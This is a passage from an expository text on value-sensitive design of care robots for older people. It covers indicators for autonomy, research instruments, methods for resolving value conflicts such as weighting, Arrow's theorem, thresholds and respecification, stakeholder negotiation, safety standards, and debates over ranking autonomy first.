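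A stricter notation helps to find such gaps. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) writes requirements as rules with a trigger, a response, a deadline and any exceptions. In its example, body sensors monitor a patient's health. Consent stands in for autonomy, and the system may measure only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. In this form, the invented rule would be that when she refuses, the robot stops talking about that dose within five seconds, unless an agreed exception applies. The notation cannot settle whether to make an exception for a medicine that is dangerous to skip, because that is a conflict between values. Software can check whether such rules contradict each other, but not whether consent is a good stand-in for autonomy.

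The researchers then choose indicators, the observable things that will count as evidence, and write down which results would mean failure.

| Norm | Requirement | Indicator | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides whether to take a dose | The robot accepts a refusal after one reminder | Refusals respected, out of refusals made | The robot raises a dose again after she has clearly refused it |
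| She decides how the robot behaves in her home | She can change the time and volume, or switch reminders off, without help | Settings she changed herself, and whether she can change one when asked | She tries and cannot, or someone else changes them without asking her |
| She decides without pressure | The robot words reminders as information and not as orders | Her own account | She takes a dose, or pretends to, so that the robot will leave her alone |

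The last norm is included because a robot can respect every refusal and still be domineering. *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, a 2018 survey, found that older people were less likely than younger people to accept the idea of meal and drink reminders. Its explanation was that a reminder can feel like an order and so threaten the listener's autonomy.

Writing down beforehand what would count as failure matters because developers can make almost any result look good afterwards. They can present rare refusals as acceptance of the robot, or frequent ones as a sign of the woman's freedom. The counts are also ambiguous. If she never refuses in four weeks, the share of refusals respected is undefined and shouldn't be read as perfect, since she may have learned that arguing is pointless. If she changes no settings, she may be content or may never have found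 the menu, so a researcher asks her to change one during a visit. She should also have a say in what counts as failure, since the study is measuring her autonomy.

The first three indicators don't cover what happens after the robot accepts a refusal. If it then reports the refusal to her son, she was not entirely free to refuse. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) argues that the ethical question includes who gains or loses control, who becomes responsible, and who can see what the older person does, as well as how much automation people want. The researchers would therefore also record who learned about each refusal and whether she knew they had.

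A robot may pass on every line of the chart and still not serve the value. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) treats norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue, and notes that fulfilling a norm may not promote the value behind it. If the robot respects every refusal and the woman still feels ordered about, the chart is wrong and the researchers have to redraw it. Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. Until such methods exist, it seems right to treat each hierarchy as a hypothesis that the trial can prove wrong.

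### What each instrument can reach

*Questionnaires* suit values that are partly about how people feel, such as a sense of control or of being respected. They are cheap, and researchers can compare the answers across people and over time. Many use Likert items, which ask how strongly a person agrees with a statement. *Four Years in Review* (2020) found that most papers at the field's main conference from 2016 to 2019 relied on data from these items, and it documented widespread errors in how researchers designed and analysed the scales. Even a sound scale can mislead if people answer it at the wrong time. In *Older adult perspectives on emotion and stigma in social robots*, participants watched a video demonstration of a robot and then rated its effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem. The scale was made for assistive devices, but the participants had not lived with the robot,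 so their ratings show what they expected.

*Interviews* can reveal more about autonomy and dignity because people can give reasons. But people may play down what bothers them or not use the researcher's word for it. *I had eyes on me to help me* reports interviews with older adults with mild cognitive impairment who had depth sensors at home to track how they walked. Most were positive, and some felt safer. Yet some avoided walking around undressed or wore thick coats indoors, and only two people used the word "privacy". An interviewer who asked whether they had privacy concerns might have recorded very few. Asking what they now did differently at home would have revealed these changes in behaviour.

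An interview also reaches only the person being interviewed. In an earlier trial, students had a Jibo robot in their rooms as a wellbeing coach, and the researchers told them that it recorded only during sessions. This reassured most of them, but *Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being* reports that roommates and guests often did not share their confidence. The researchers learned this only because the students mentioned it, so a study that aims to find out how guests feel has to ask them directly.

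*Diaries* can record what happens between visits, such as a reminder that interrupted a phone call or an evening when the robot provided company, but people often fill them in late. According to *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care*, patients have completed paper diaries in the car park before an appointment, and a third of days had entries even though nobody had opened the booklet on those days. Time-stamped electronic diaries reduce this problem. In *Evaluation of compliance and accuracy in Parkinson's disease motor symptom tracking*, a 2025 comparison, 37.5% of paper entries showed no agreement with the clinical notes, compared with 6.25% of entries in a phone app. But an app does not help a person who cannot remember to open it, and an older person who struggles with the app may write about those difficulties instead of the robot.

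*Robot logs* are the best source for what the robot did and when. They can show whether it repeated a reminder, who changed a setting and what it sent over the network. They are much less reliable about people, as the Roboceptionist's overcount of its users showed. Medicine has long had the same problem with pill bottles that record each opening. *Medication Adherence Measures* explains that this method assumes a person who opens the bottle takes the dose, but people can open it without doing so. People can also take doses without opening the bottle. *Measuring adherence to antiretroviral therapy in northern Tanzania* describes a patient whose bottle stayed shut for six weeks because the patient had gone travelling and left it at home.

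Logs and personal accounts are therefore more informative together. In *Motivational Interviewing Counseling to Increase Endocrine Therapy Adherence in Diverse Patients*, 31% of the women who said they took their medicine reliably fell short of that according to the bottle record. Part of the gap may be because the women described the last two weeks, while the record covered a year. In *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, a pilot trial from 2018, electronic inhaler records and patients' own reports both showed better adherence among those with a robot. That agreement makes the health finding more credible, but it doesn't show whether the robot respected patients' autonomy, since a robot that nagged them into complying might produce the same figures.

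Disagreement between measures can itself be a finding. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* describes an earlier field study of a reminder robot for older people. The robot often failed to deliver reminders on time, users frequently cancelled those that came, and only a third found the function useful. Yet reminders were among the robot's highest-rated features. Perhaps people were rating the idea of being reminded. Whatever the reason, neither liking nor use was an adequate measure of the value the reminders were meant to serve.

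*Direct observation* is the only one of these instruments that captures the way people do things. An observer can see that a woman waits for the robot to leave before she undresses, or that a carer stops chatting when it comes in, which makes observation valuable for studying dignity and human contact. But people behave differently when someone is watching, and an observer can't see why they act as they do. A woman who takes her medication at once may be willing or intimidated. An observer's presence is also hardest to justify in the bathroom or bedroom, where the moments that matter most for dignity occur.

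### A receptionist robot and questions its users could not answer

Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025), in *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, describe a pilot that went wrong in turning values into indicators. They installed an ARI social robot as a receptionist at Østfold University College in Norway. It gave information about courses and campus life in English and Norwegian, and could ask for a visitor's name and email address. The team wanted to know how users would judge a robot built to SecuRoPS, a framework for the secure and ethical use of social robots in public places. Thirty-five staff and students took part for about 20 minutes each, including the forms, and then answered eight yes-or-no questions with room for comments.

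The answers were mostly favourable. On cybersecurity, 84.8% were favourable, and 90% of respondents thought that the robot complied with privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. But the cybersecurity question asked people whether they could see any vulnerabilities in the robot's design, and someone without specialist training will usually see none, whether or not the robot is well protected. An indicator is useful only if its result would change when the robot fails to serve the value, and this one's probably would not.

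Compliance with the GDPR depends on matters such as who can read the data and how long the college keeps it. Participants knew only what the researchers had told them about these matters. According to the information sheet, the robot would collect nothing through its camera and would ask before saving a name, so participants who answered "yes" may largely have been repeating the team's assurance. The percentages also cannot all come from 35 answers, so some people skipped questions, perhaps because they realised they could not judge.

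These figures measure confidence, and Oruma and colleagues partly read them that way. They wrote that the safeguards seemed effective in building confidence, and they acknowledged that some participants may have confused cybersecurity with data privacy. They recommended that future studies add behavioural measures such as interaction logs and time spent with the robot. These would help measure engagement but would not reveal an unprotected network connection. Several participants suggested that the robot announce its GDPR compliance aloud, and the team took up the idea. The announcement would probably raise the score without changing what happens to anyone's data.

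The team had covered the robot's cameras, stored names only on the robot and put its connection behind a firewall, but the survey did not test these protections. A security specialist could have tried to break in, and a researcher could have searched the robot's storage after a visitor asked for their data to be deleted. A data protection lawyer could have judged compliance from the documents. Visitors were better placed to judge accessibility, because the screen and keyboard were in front of them. Accessibility received the lowest score, 60.6%, and the team learned from visitors' comments what to fix: the screen was too high for wheelchair users, and the robot offered neither speech input nor sign language.

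## Methods for choosing when values conflict

A team that observes several values in a trial may find that the design that does best on one does worst on another. For example, a camera that helps a robot notice a missed dose also films the kitchen, and an alarm that is hard to ignore also makes it hard for the user to refuse the reminder.

In 2015 Van de Poel gave three conditions for calling such a situation a *value conflict*. First, there must be at least two options and at least two values that matter to the choice. Second, at least two of these values must favour different options. Third, no value may trump all the others. A value trumps the others if even a small gain in it outweighs any loss in them. If one design is best for every value, the team can choose it. If safety trumps everything, the team chooses the safest design and uses the other values only to break ties. The methods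 below are for teams that have not fixed such a ranking in advance.

A single designer can face a value conflict. Van de Poel gives the example of a car designer who wants a safe and sustainable car. A lighter car uses less energy, but a low weight makes it harder to include airbags and anti-lock brakes. This conflict would remain even if everyone agreed on how important both values are. He distinguishes it from disagreement between stakeholders, who may differ on whether a value is relevant, how important it is compared with others, what it means, or what it requires of a particular design.

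All four could arise over the invented medicine robot. The son may not see what privacy has to do with a pillbox. He may accept that it is relevant but put his mother's safety first. The mother may think of privacy as control over what others learn, while the neighbour thinks of it as not being recorded. Or mother and son may agree on everything except whether the robot should wait ten minutes or an hour before reminding her. Averaging people's scores would hide these differences. If she gives a design 2 out of 10 for autonomy and he gives it 8, the average is 5, which matches neither person's view.

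### Three designs and no winner

In the invented example, the team is choosing among three designs and has agreed on scores out of 10 for autonomy, safety and privacy. Safety here means that the woman is not harmed by missing her medicine.

Design A watches with a camera, reports to no one and accepts a refusal. It scores 9 for autonomy, 6 for privacy because the pictures stay in the robot, and 3 for safety because nobody else learns that she has missed a dose. Design B has the same camera but tells a nurse about a missed dose, which raises safety to 9 and lowers privacy to 2. She can still refuse, but not unnoticed, so autonomy falls to 6. Design C has no camera and sounds an alarm until she opens the box. It scores 8 for privacy and 7 for safety, but 2 for autonomy.

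| Design | Autonomy | Safety | Privacy | Total, equal weights | Total, safety doubled | Total, privacy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 26 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 24 | 25 |

This is a value conflict, since A is best for autonomy, B for safety and C for privacy. Comparing the designs in pairs and preferring whichever is better on more values does not resolve it, because each design loses to another by two values to one. A beats B on autonomy and privacy, B beats C on autonomy and safety, and C beats A on safety and privacy.

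When majority comparisons run in a circle, with robot A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a team that does not notice may let the order of its meetings decide. Comparing A with B first, then the winner with C, selects C. Starting with B and C selects A, and starting with C and A selects B. Whoever wrote the agenda would have chosen the robot, although every step would look like a fair majority decision.

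Adding up the scores avoids the circle, but the winner then depends on the weights. With equal weights, A wins with 18 points to 17 each for B and C. If the team counts safety twice, B wins with 26, and if it counts privacy twice instead, C wins with 25. Even the result with equal weights is fragile, because A leads by one point and few teams could defend their scores that precisely.

Weighting is still useful for showing what a choice depends on. A team can fix its weights before anyone scores the designs, then report which other weights would have changed the winner. A reader who cares more about safety than the team did can then see that B would have come first. The team shouldn't present A's 18 points as a measurement taken in the woman's home.

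### Arrow's theorem

A better formula might seem to be the answer, but there is a limit to what any formula can do. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could turn its members' rankings of several options into one ranking for the group. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the same problem arises in engineering design, with values in place of the group's members. Each value puts the designs in an order, and the team wants a rule that combines these orders. Arrow's conditions then become:

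- Collective rationality: the rule ranks all the designs, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any order in which a value may put the designs.
- The Pareto principle: if one design is better than another on every value, the rule puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks two designs does not depend on whether a third is on the list.
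- No dictator: no single value determines the ranking whatever the others favour.

Arrow proved that with at least two values and at least three designs, no rule that uses only the order of the designs under each value can meet all five conditions. Majority comparison breaks collective rationality because it can rank the designs in a circle.

Other familiar rules fail other conditions. Suppose the team gives three points to the best design on each value, two to the next and one to the worst. All three designs then get six points. If the manufacturer withdraws C, the team gives two points to the better remaining design on each value and one to the other, so A gets five points and B four. A now beats B instead of tying with it, although nothing about either design has changed, so this rule breaks independence.

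Giving an important value extra votes in the majority comparison does not help either. If safety has two votes, B beats C and C beats A by three to one, so B should beat A, but A and B tie. If safety has three votes, the ranking becomes consistent, but only because safety now outvotes autonomy and privacy together in every comparison, which makes it the dictator that the last condition forbids.

Economists later proved a very similar theorem for rules that pick only the best option, so designers who will build only one robot can't avoid the problem by doing without a full ranking. A better objection is to the Pareto principle, because how much we want of one thing can depend on how much we have of another. In Van de Poel's example, looking robust is a merit in a safe car but may be a fault in an unsafe one. Similarly, a robot that often misses doses may be better if it doesn't look reliable.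 A team that scores trustworthy appearance and actual reliability as separate merits would overlook this.

The theorem excludes only a general procedure that works for every possible set of rankings. A particular team choosing among three designs may still have a good choice, and the theorem does not apply to teams that know more than how the designs rank on each value.

### What stronger measurements would require

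The scores out of 10 may show only the order of the designs on each value. Suppose another researcher had given A 1 for safety instead of 3. B would still be the safest design and A the least safe, but A's total with equal weights would drop from 18 to 16, moving it from first place to last. The team should not add up the scores unless it can explain why A deserves a 3 and not a 1.

Three kinds of stronger measurement would let the team combine the values without breaking conditions like Arrow's. One is to measure every value on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, so the team could meaningfully call one design twice as private as another. The team could then multiply each design's scores, which would put A first with 162. Changing any scale's units would not change the order of the designs. But it is hard to say what safety multiplied by privacy would mean, and Franssen doubted that anyone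 can measure mental things such as preferences on a ratio scale.

Cost-benefit analysis goes further and expresses every value in money. To find a price for something nobody sells, analysts often ask people what they would pay for it. But people tend to name a much lower sum when asked what they would pay to keep a piece of nature than when asked what they would accept for giving it up. Their answers might well differ in the same way if they were asked what they would pay to keep a camera out of their kitchen and what they would accept for letting one in. A hundred euros also means more to someone who has little money, so the method can give more weight to the preferences of well-off families.

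The team could also measure the values on scales that share a unit, so that it knows how much safety makes up for the loss of a point of privacy. Adding the scores with equal weights assumed that one point is worth the same on every scale, and doubling the weight of safety assumed that a point of safety is worth two of anything else. To justify either assumption, the team would have to ask questions such as how many more missed doses a month the woman would accept to be rid of the camera. She may be able to answer, but her answer will probably depend on how many doses she already misses, since going from none to one is different from going from ten to eleven. It may also depend on the medicine. A single exchange rate between safety and privacy would then be wrong for most of the scale.

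A common scale of levels is the least demanding of the three. The team must be able to judge whether A's safety is worse than B's privacy, but not by how much. It can then use the *maximin* rule, which selects the design whose worst score is highest. The lowest score is 3 for A and 2 for both B and C, so the rule selects A. This makes sense for a team that mainly wants to avoid a serious failure on any value, but it can produce odd results. If a new version of A scored 10 for autonomy and privacy but 2.5 for safety, the rule would still select the old version.

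All these methods except maximin rest on the idea that enough of one value can make up for the loss of another. The philosopher Joseph Raz denied this for some values. He argued that someone willing to betray a friend for money fails to understand what friendship is, however large the sum. Psychologists call exchanges that people refuse even to consider *taboo trade-offs*. One explanation is that people are obliged to secure a certain minimum of some values. No gain elsewhere compensates for falling below that minimum, but above it people can trade quite freely. This seems right for care robots. It would be strange to offer a woman better privacy in return for being allowed to bully her into taking her tablets, but reasonable to ask whether she would accept a louder chime if it meant fewer missed doses.

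### A minimum for every value

A *threshold* is the minimum score a design must reach on a value, however well it scores on others. *Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing any design that reaches every threshold. The team compares each score only with its own minimum, so it does not have to compare safety with privacy. However, the method sorts designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones without ranking them, so it may leave several designs or none.

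A threshold of 5 for every value rules out all three options, because A scores 3 on safety, B scores 2 on privacy and C scores 2 on autonomy. A threshold of 4 also rules out all three, but at 3, only A would pass. Whether there will be a robot therefore depends on a number that someone picked because it was in the middle of the scale, and a team that wanted A could easily have found reasons to set the threshold at 3.

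Thresholds can also be too rigid. A threshold rejects a design that is far better than its rivals on two values but falls just short on the third, just as it rejects a poor design. Rejecting the better design is acceptable if the threshold marks the point where the team would break an obligation to someone, but hard to defend if the threshold is only a round number.

If the thresholds do express obligations, a value conflict can become a *moral dilemma*, in which the team ought to do several things and can't do them all. It should protect the woman from a dangerous missed dose, respect her refusals and keep strangers out of her private life, but none of the three designs lets it do all three. Van de Poel suggested a sequence for such cases. The team first uses clear and uncontroversial obligations to exclude unacceptable designs. It then tries to develop better ones, even if some have already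 passed. If several pass in the end, it may trade values off against each other, since every remaining design meets the minimums. If none passes, it has to ask whether to build anything. In the invented example, the son could go on telephoning at eight instead of using a robot.

### Respecifying the values and finding a fourth design

Before giving up, the team can try *respecification*, which means easing a conflict between values by finding another adequate way to spell out one of them. This works because designers compare particular requirements that stand for safety and privacy, never the values themselves.

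Refrigerator coolants provide a real case of conflicting values. After the ban on CFCs in the 1990s, manufacturers needed a new coolant that was neither toxic nor flammable and did little harm to the atmosphere. These goals conflicted because compounds that break down sooner in the atmosphere contain more hydrogen and burn more easily. The industry at first preferred HFC-134a, which met its thresholds, but environmental groups objected that it contributed too much to global warming. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification institute approved the refrigerator as safe. The meaning of safety had changed from a coolant that does not burn to a refrigerator that is very unlikely to explode, which engineers could achieve with propane or isobutane. Other European manufacturers followed.

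The same kind of question helps with the medicine robot. The camera's purpose was to reveal missed doses, and a sensor in the box can detect most of them, although a person can open the box without taking the medicine. B scored badly on privacy partly because a nurse received information that the woman had not chosen to share. If privacy means control over who learns what, a message to the nurse is not an intrusion when the woman has chosen it. Autonomy can likewise include both refusing a tablet and deciding what should happen afterwards.

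These changes lead to design D. It has a sensor in the box and no camera, and the woman chooses in advance whom it tells about a missed dose and when. She might have it tell her son after two hours, and the nurse only if she misses two doses in a row. The robot reminds her once and accepts a refusal. D is partly a respecification and partly an *innovation*, a new technical option that eases the conflict. With these settings, the team estimates 8 for autonomy, 7 for safety and 7 for privacy.

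D passes the threshold of 5 on every value. Its total is 22 with equal weights and 29 with either safety or privacy doubled, so it wins under all three sets of weights in the table. The values still conflict, however, because A offers slightly more autonomy, B more safety and C more privacy. If the team counted safety four times, B would beat D by 44 to 43, although B would still fail on privacy. D's scores are also only estimates, since nobody has lived with that robot.

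Respecification is open to abuse because changing a definition is easier than changing a robot. A manufacturer of design B could redefine privacy as "only health professionals receive the data" and raise the score without altering anything in the woman's kitchen. One useful test is whether a person who cared about the value under its old description would agree that the new one meets the same concern. The refrigerator passes, since people wanted a non-flammable coolant to prevent kitchen fires. D also passes, as long as the woman actually controls the settings. If her son chooses them on installation day, D is much closer to B than its description suggests.

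She may regret a choice made in advance, for example if she decides in January that the nurse should know and changes her mind in March. The robot therefore has to let her change the setting, and it should warn her before it sends a message. She might also choose that nobody should ever be told. D would then be no safer than A, scoring about 3, and would fail the threshold, so the team still has to decide whether to offer that option. This conflict is smaller than the original one and easier to discuss because it depends on the particular medicine and what happens if she misses it. If it is a vitamin tablet, for example, there is little reason to withhold the choice.

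### When the people affected disagree

D looks good on the team's own scores, but the woman, her son and the nurse may still want different robots. Value sensitive design handles such cases with a method called value dams and flows. As Van de Poel describes it, a *value dam* is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, so designers should normally avoid it. A *value flow* is a feature that most or all stakeholders want, so designers should normally include it. Strong opposition from a minority is enough to create a dam, so the method protects small groups more than a vote would.

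His account of a Dutch sea defence shows how the method can guide invention. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in Zeeland. Environmentalists and fishermen wanted higher dikes instead, because closing the estuary would end the tides and destroy a valuable habitat. The government's water agency strongly opposed leaving it open. Complete closure and no closure were therefore both value dams. In 1972 students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close when a flood threatened. Being able to open and close was a value flow, since it served both safety and ecology.

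In the invented example, the camera is a value dam for the woman and for the neighbour who visits her, and the alarm that won't stop is another. The nurse strongly opposes any design that never reports a missed dose of a dangerous medicine. Everyone likes the sensor in the box. These answers point towards D without anyone having to compare a 6 with a 7. But the team has to decide how strong an objection must be to count, preferably before hearing the answers. It also has to ask for reasons, as in the first interviews, because an objection to the colour of the casing probably doesn't concern a value. If the woman refuses every design that tells anyone about a missed dose and the nurse refuses every design that doesn't, the method can only show that they are deadlocked.

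They can then negotiate. The son might give up the camera if the robot tells him about a missed dose after one hour instead of four. Negotiation produces decisions, and people often keep to a compromise they helped to make. But Van de Poel warned that the powerful tend to prevail, even when the design they favour is morally unacceptable. The son may be paying for the robot, and the nurse's employer may say that visits will stop unless someone monitors the doses. The woman depends on both of them and has little to offer in return. People who take no part in the negotiation, such as the neighbour or the next resident to use the robot, are in an even weaker position.

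One reply is to replace bargaining with deliberation, the same joint examination of reasons that can help a team choose its values. Paying for the robot can help someone win a negotiation, but it is a poor reason for filming someone else's kitchen. Deliberation does not have to end in full agreement. The political philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for agreement on some matters among people who still disagree about the values or theories behind them. For example, the woman, the nurse and the son can all sign a requirement that the robot have no camera, even though the woman may want this because she feels watched, the nurse because a camera would film her at work, and the son because a camera costs too much.

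The reply is correct about the rules of the discussion but weaker in practice. Staff and adult children are often more used to meetings than an 84-year-old is, and she may soften an objection because her son is sitting beside her. The team can talk to her alone first and let her bring someone who works for neither the family nor the care provider. The team would also be wise to keep some matters out of the bargain by fixing minimums before the talks begin. It can then judge the agreement by whether it meets them, and not just by whether everyone has signed. The stronger parties could try to influence the minimums instead, which is a good reason to take as many as possible from outside the team.

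### Which thresholds come from outside

Outside thresholds can come from law, technical standards and professional or moral obligations. Laws and standards change, so a team has to check which versions are current when its trial begins.

The main international standard for physical safety is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots that move about as servants, assist a person's body or carry people. It requires manufacturers to reduce hazards to an acceptable level, including hazards from charging batteries, moving parts and wrong autonomous decisions. It excludes toys and medical devices, so it would not apply to a reminder robot that the law treats as a medical device. It also states that in 2014 there was no complete, internationally recognised set of pain or injury limits for collisions, so even for physical safety a team cannot look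 up every number it needs.

Experience has since led ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, to revise the standard. According to *ISO/PWI 13482*, a British Standards Institution notice about the proposed revision, there was little experience of service robots in real use in 2014, and the first edition paid too little attention to the differences between types of robot. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. It will replace the 2014 text and also covers commercial service robots. The contents list of the version sent out for comment in 2024 includes separate parts on mental stress, cyber security and data privacy. The first edition had no separate clause on cyber security or data privacy.

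These standards mostly concern harm that a robot might cause through its actions or failures. In the invented example, design A scored low on safety for a different reason, because nobody would learn about a missed dose. A robot could satisfy ISO 13482 by never bumping into the woman and still leave her without her medicine for a week. Whoever prescribes the medicine has to set the threshold for that danger, because they can say how late a dose may be before it matters.

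BS 8611 describes psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones and gives guidance on eliminating or reducing them. The current edition (BSI, 2023) replaced *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2016) in March 2023. A team using it to review design C would have good reason to treat the unstoppable alarm as a hazard, even if the sound did not damage anyone's hearing. However, it is a guide and does not convert distress or humiliation into a score out of 10.

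IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2021), sets out a process for identifying the ethical values that matter to stakeholders, ranking them and tracing them through to the design. The standard is still active, and IEEE lists no project to revise it. International bodies adopted the same text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. Its use is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a product is legal. The process does not supply a privacy threshold, but a team can use it to record who set the threshold, why, and which requirement resulted. That record helps others to challenge the threshold.

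Law sets firmer requirements. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the Irish standards body, explains that the European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the existing directive without a transition period. Autonomous mobile machines must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. If a machine's behaviour can evolve through machine learning, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how it may behave after sale, and the machine must store data each time its safety software makes a decision. These safety records can also affect privacy, so a team should include them when it maps who receives which data.

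A minimum set by an outside body may not be a good one, because a standard may reflect what manufacturers could afford and a care home's policy may mainly protect the home. Van de Poel therefore advised teams to begin with clear moral obligations that hardly anyone disputes. One of these is to respect a competent adult's refusal of medicine, so a team can exclude design C without deciding whether it scores 2 or 4 for autonomy. Design B fails because it sends health information to someone without asking the woman. Whether design A fails depends on what the tablets are for.

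## Ranking values in advance or case by case

Laws and clear moral duties rule out some designs, but a team still has to choose among the rest. It can rank values before the trial and apply that ranking to every conflict, or judge each conflict by what is at stake. Both approaches have defenders in the literature on care robots, and they are more similar than they appear.

### A ranking with autonomy first

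Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, proposed a ranking of values for robots that live with older people. They wrote it for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion. They had in mind people who were frail and often alone, but able to make their own decisions. They ranked autonomy, which they defined as being able to set one's goals in life and choose the means to them, ahead of five other values.

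| Value | Meaning | How it can conflict with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Acting on one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources | Someone would rather have things fetched than stay mobile |
| Enablement | Having the means to carry out one's choices | Regaining an ability can take exercises the person would rather skip |
| Safety | Being able to avoid pain or harm | Someone would rather risk a bruise than use a walking frame |
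| Privacy | Pursuing one's goals unobserved | Seldom, since people who are unobserved can test their own limits and plan around them |
| Social connectedness | Regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to chosen strangers | Someone dislikes the company on offer and prefers to be alone |

Their main argument is that older people should be treated the same as younger adults. A younger adult who forgets things, or who cannot walk far after an accident, still decides whom to see and which risks to take. Treating an older person differently requires a reason that bears on their ability to decide, and neither stiff joints nor ordinary forgetfulness affects that ability.

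Sorell and Draper rejected ranking safety first. A badly injured person can do little with her autonomy, but many risks are much smaller than that. If someone would rather risk a week of bruises than stay in her chair, the robot should let her get up, as most people would let a younger adult. They accepted that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they wanted the bar for interfering to stay high because a sufficiently cautious safety rule would leave an older person hardly any choices.

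The ranking affects the design. The user can switch off prompts about the walking frame and turn them back on later. A sensor that detects an untaken tablet alerts the user rather than a distant carer, and the user decides whether to take it. If a flood sensor goes off, the robot may cut the water supply, but it then asks the householder what to do next.

Sorell and Draper also allowed exceptions. A robot should refuse to drop its owner from a balcony even if she asks it to, because it can't normally tell whether the request is competent and really her own. It may sometimes report a fall against her wishes. Autonomy therefore works as a presumption and does not trump the other values in Van de Poel's sense. The robot follows her choice unless there is a strong reason not to, and carers who want to know something about her life or veto a decision generally have to justify it.

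They considered the objection that this ignores the people whose work makes the older person's choices possible. Perhaps someone who depends heavily on others should have less freedom to take risks that would make her even more dependent. They answered that the robot's users would have only moderate physical disabilities and nearly all their mental abilities, so the hardest trade-offs would not arise. The answer is reasonable, but it means the framework offers little guidance for a person with dementia or someone who needs care around the clock.

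Liedo (2024) later took a stricter position in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*. Starting from care ethics and a view of autonomy as something people exercise within relationships, Liedo concluded that home robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically, that is, override people's choices for their own good. Taken literally, this would forbid a robot from reporting a fall against its owner's wishes.

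### What the focus groups made of it

Draper and Sorell then asked whether older people and carers would rank the values the same way. Jenkins and Draper (2015) describe the 21 focus groups, which had 123 participants in the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. Some groups consisted of people aged 62 to 95, some of relatives and friends who looked after an older person, and some of paid carers.

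The groups discussed four fictional people who live with a robot. Maria's robot urges her to move about and take her medicine, and health staff can read its records. Frank's daughter wants the robot to connect him with an online forum about fishing, and he resists. Nina is rude to her carers, so her robot reacts badly to rudeness. Louis often falls but will not let the robot alert his family, and he uses it to gamble online.

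Participants usually looked for a compromise first. Frank could try the forum once before rejecting it, and Maria could move her exercise to avoid missing a favourite programme. Some participants assumed that the user had agreed to certain rules before the robot arrived and should keep to them. If they found no compromise, older people tended to think that the user should have the final say, and family carers accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers conceded less. One group told the imaginary Louis that an alert after a fall was the least they would accept if he wanted their support at home.

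Falls were the main exception. The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help if Louis could not get up, even if he had told it not to. He could still choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited. Zhong and Schmiedel sum up the outcome as support for putting autonomy first, except where safety was at risk.

That is a fair summary, although the groups supported the ranking less directly than it suggests. The researchers wrote the scenarios around conflicts between their own six values, so participants had little opportunity to raise a seventh. The participants were also reacting to stories and had not lived with the robot. In the case of falls, the compromise they proposed most often gave Louis time to get up before the robot raised the alarm, so they were not simply putting safety above autonomy. The likely harm is greater after ten minutes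 on the floor than after one, but his wish and the general importance of safety are the same.

### The argument for deciding by context

The case against a fixed ranking generalises from examples like this one. It can be set out in five steps:

1. What a value requires depends on the place and the moment. In a corridor, privacy may mean that a robot does not mention a resident's health aloud. In a bathroom, it may mean that nobody watches her at all.
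2. The amount at stake varies too. Missing a vitamin tablet and missing a dose of a vital medicine both count against safety, but one matters far more.
3. A team should settle a conflict by what each option would do to the people involved, and not by how important the values are in general.
4. The value that ought to prevail can therefore change from one situation to the next, even if everyone's values stay the same.
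5. A fixed ranking picks the same winner every time, so it will sometimes pick the wrong one.

The claim that requirements vary has plenty of support. In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people and concluded that most of the benefits and dangers depend on the setting, the device, its task and the people concerned. The same monitoring can help one person stay at home for longer and seriously invade another's privacy. They also warned that much of this literature consists of hopes and fears without solid evidence, so it is a better guide to which effects could vary than to how often they do. Abbo and colleagues likewise describe the values that arise between people and robots as sensitive to context and liable to change over time.

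Hardly anyone denies that the stakes vary, and Sorell and Draper themselves distinguish a bruise from a major injury. The dispute is over whether the stakes should decide which value takes priority. A defender of a strict ranking can argue that some claims hold however much harm follows, such as a competent adult's refusal of medicine. This seems right for a small number of duties, which a team can treat as thresholds. It is much less plausible for a whole ranking, because few people would say that any gain in privacy, however slight, outweighs any amount of companionship.

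A defender of rankings can also write in exceptions, for example that autonomy comes first unless the person has been on the floor for ten minutes. This works, but as exceptions accumulate, the ranking turns into a list of decisions made in advance about particular situations. The remaining dispute is about when to decide and who has to justify the decision.

### Inconsistency and excuses

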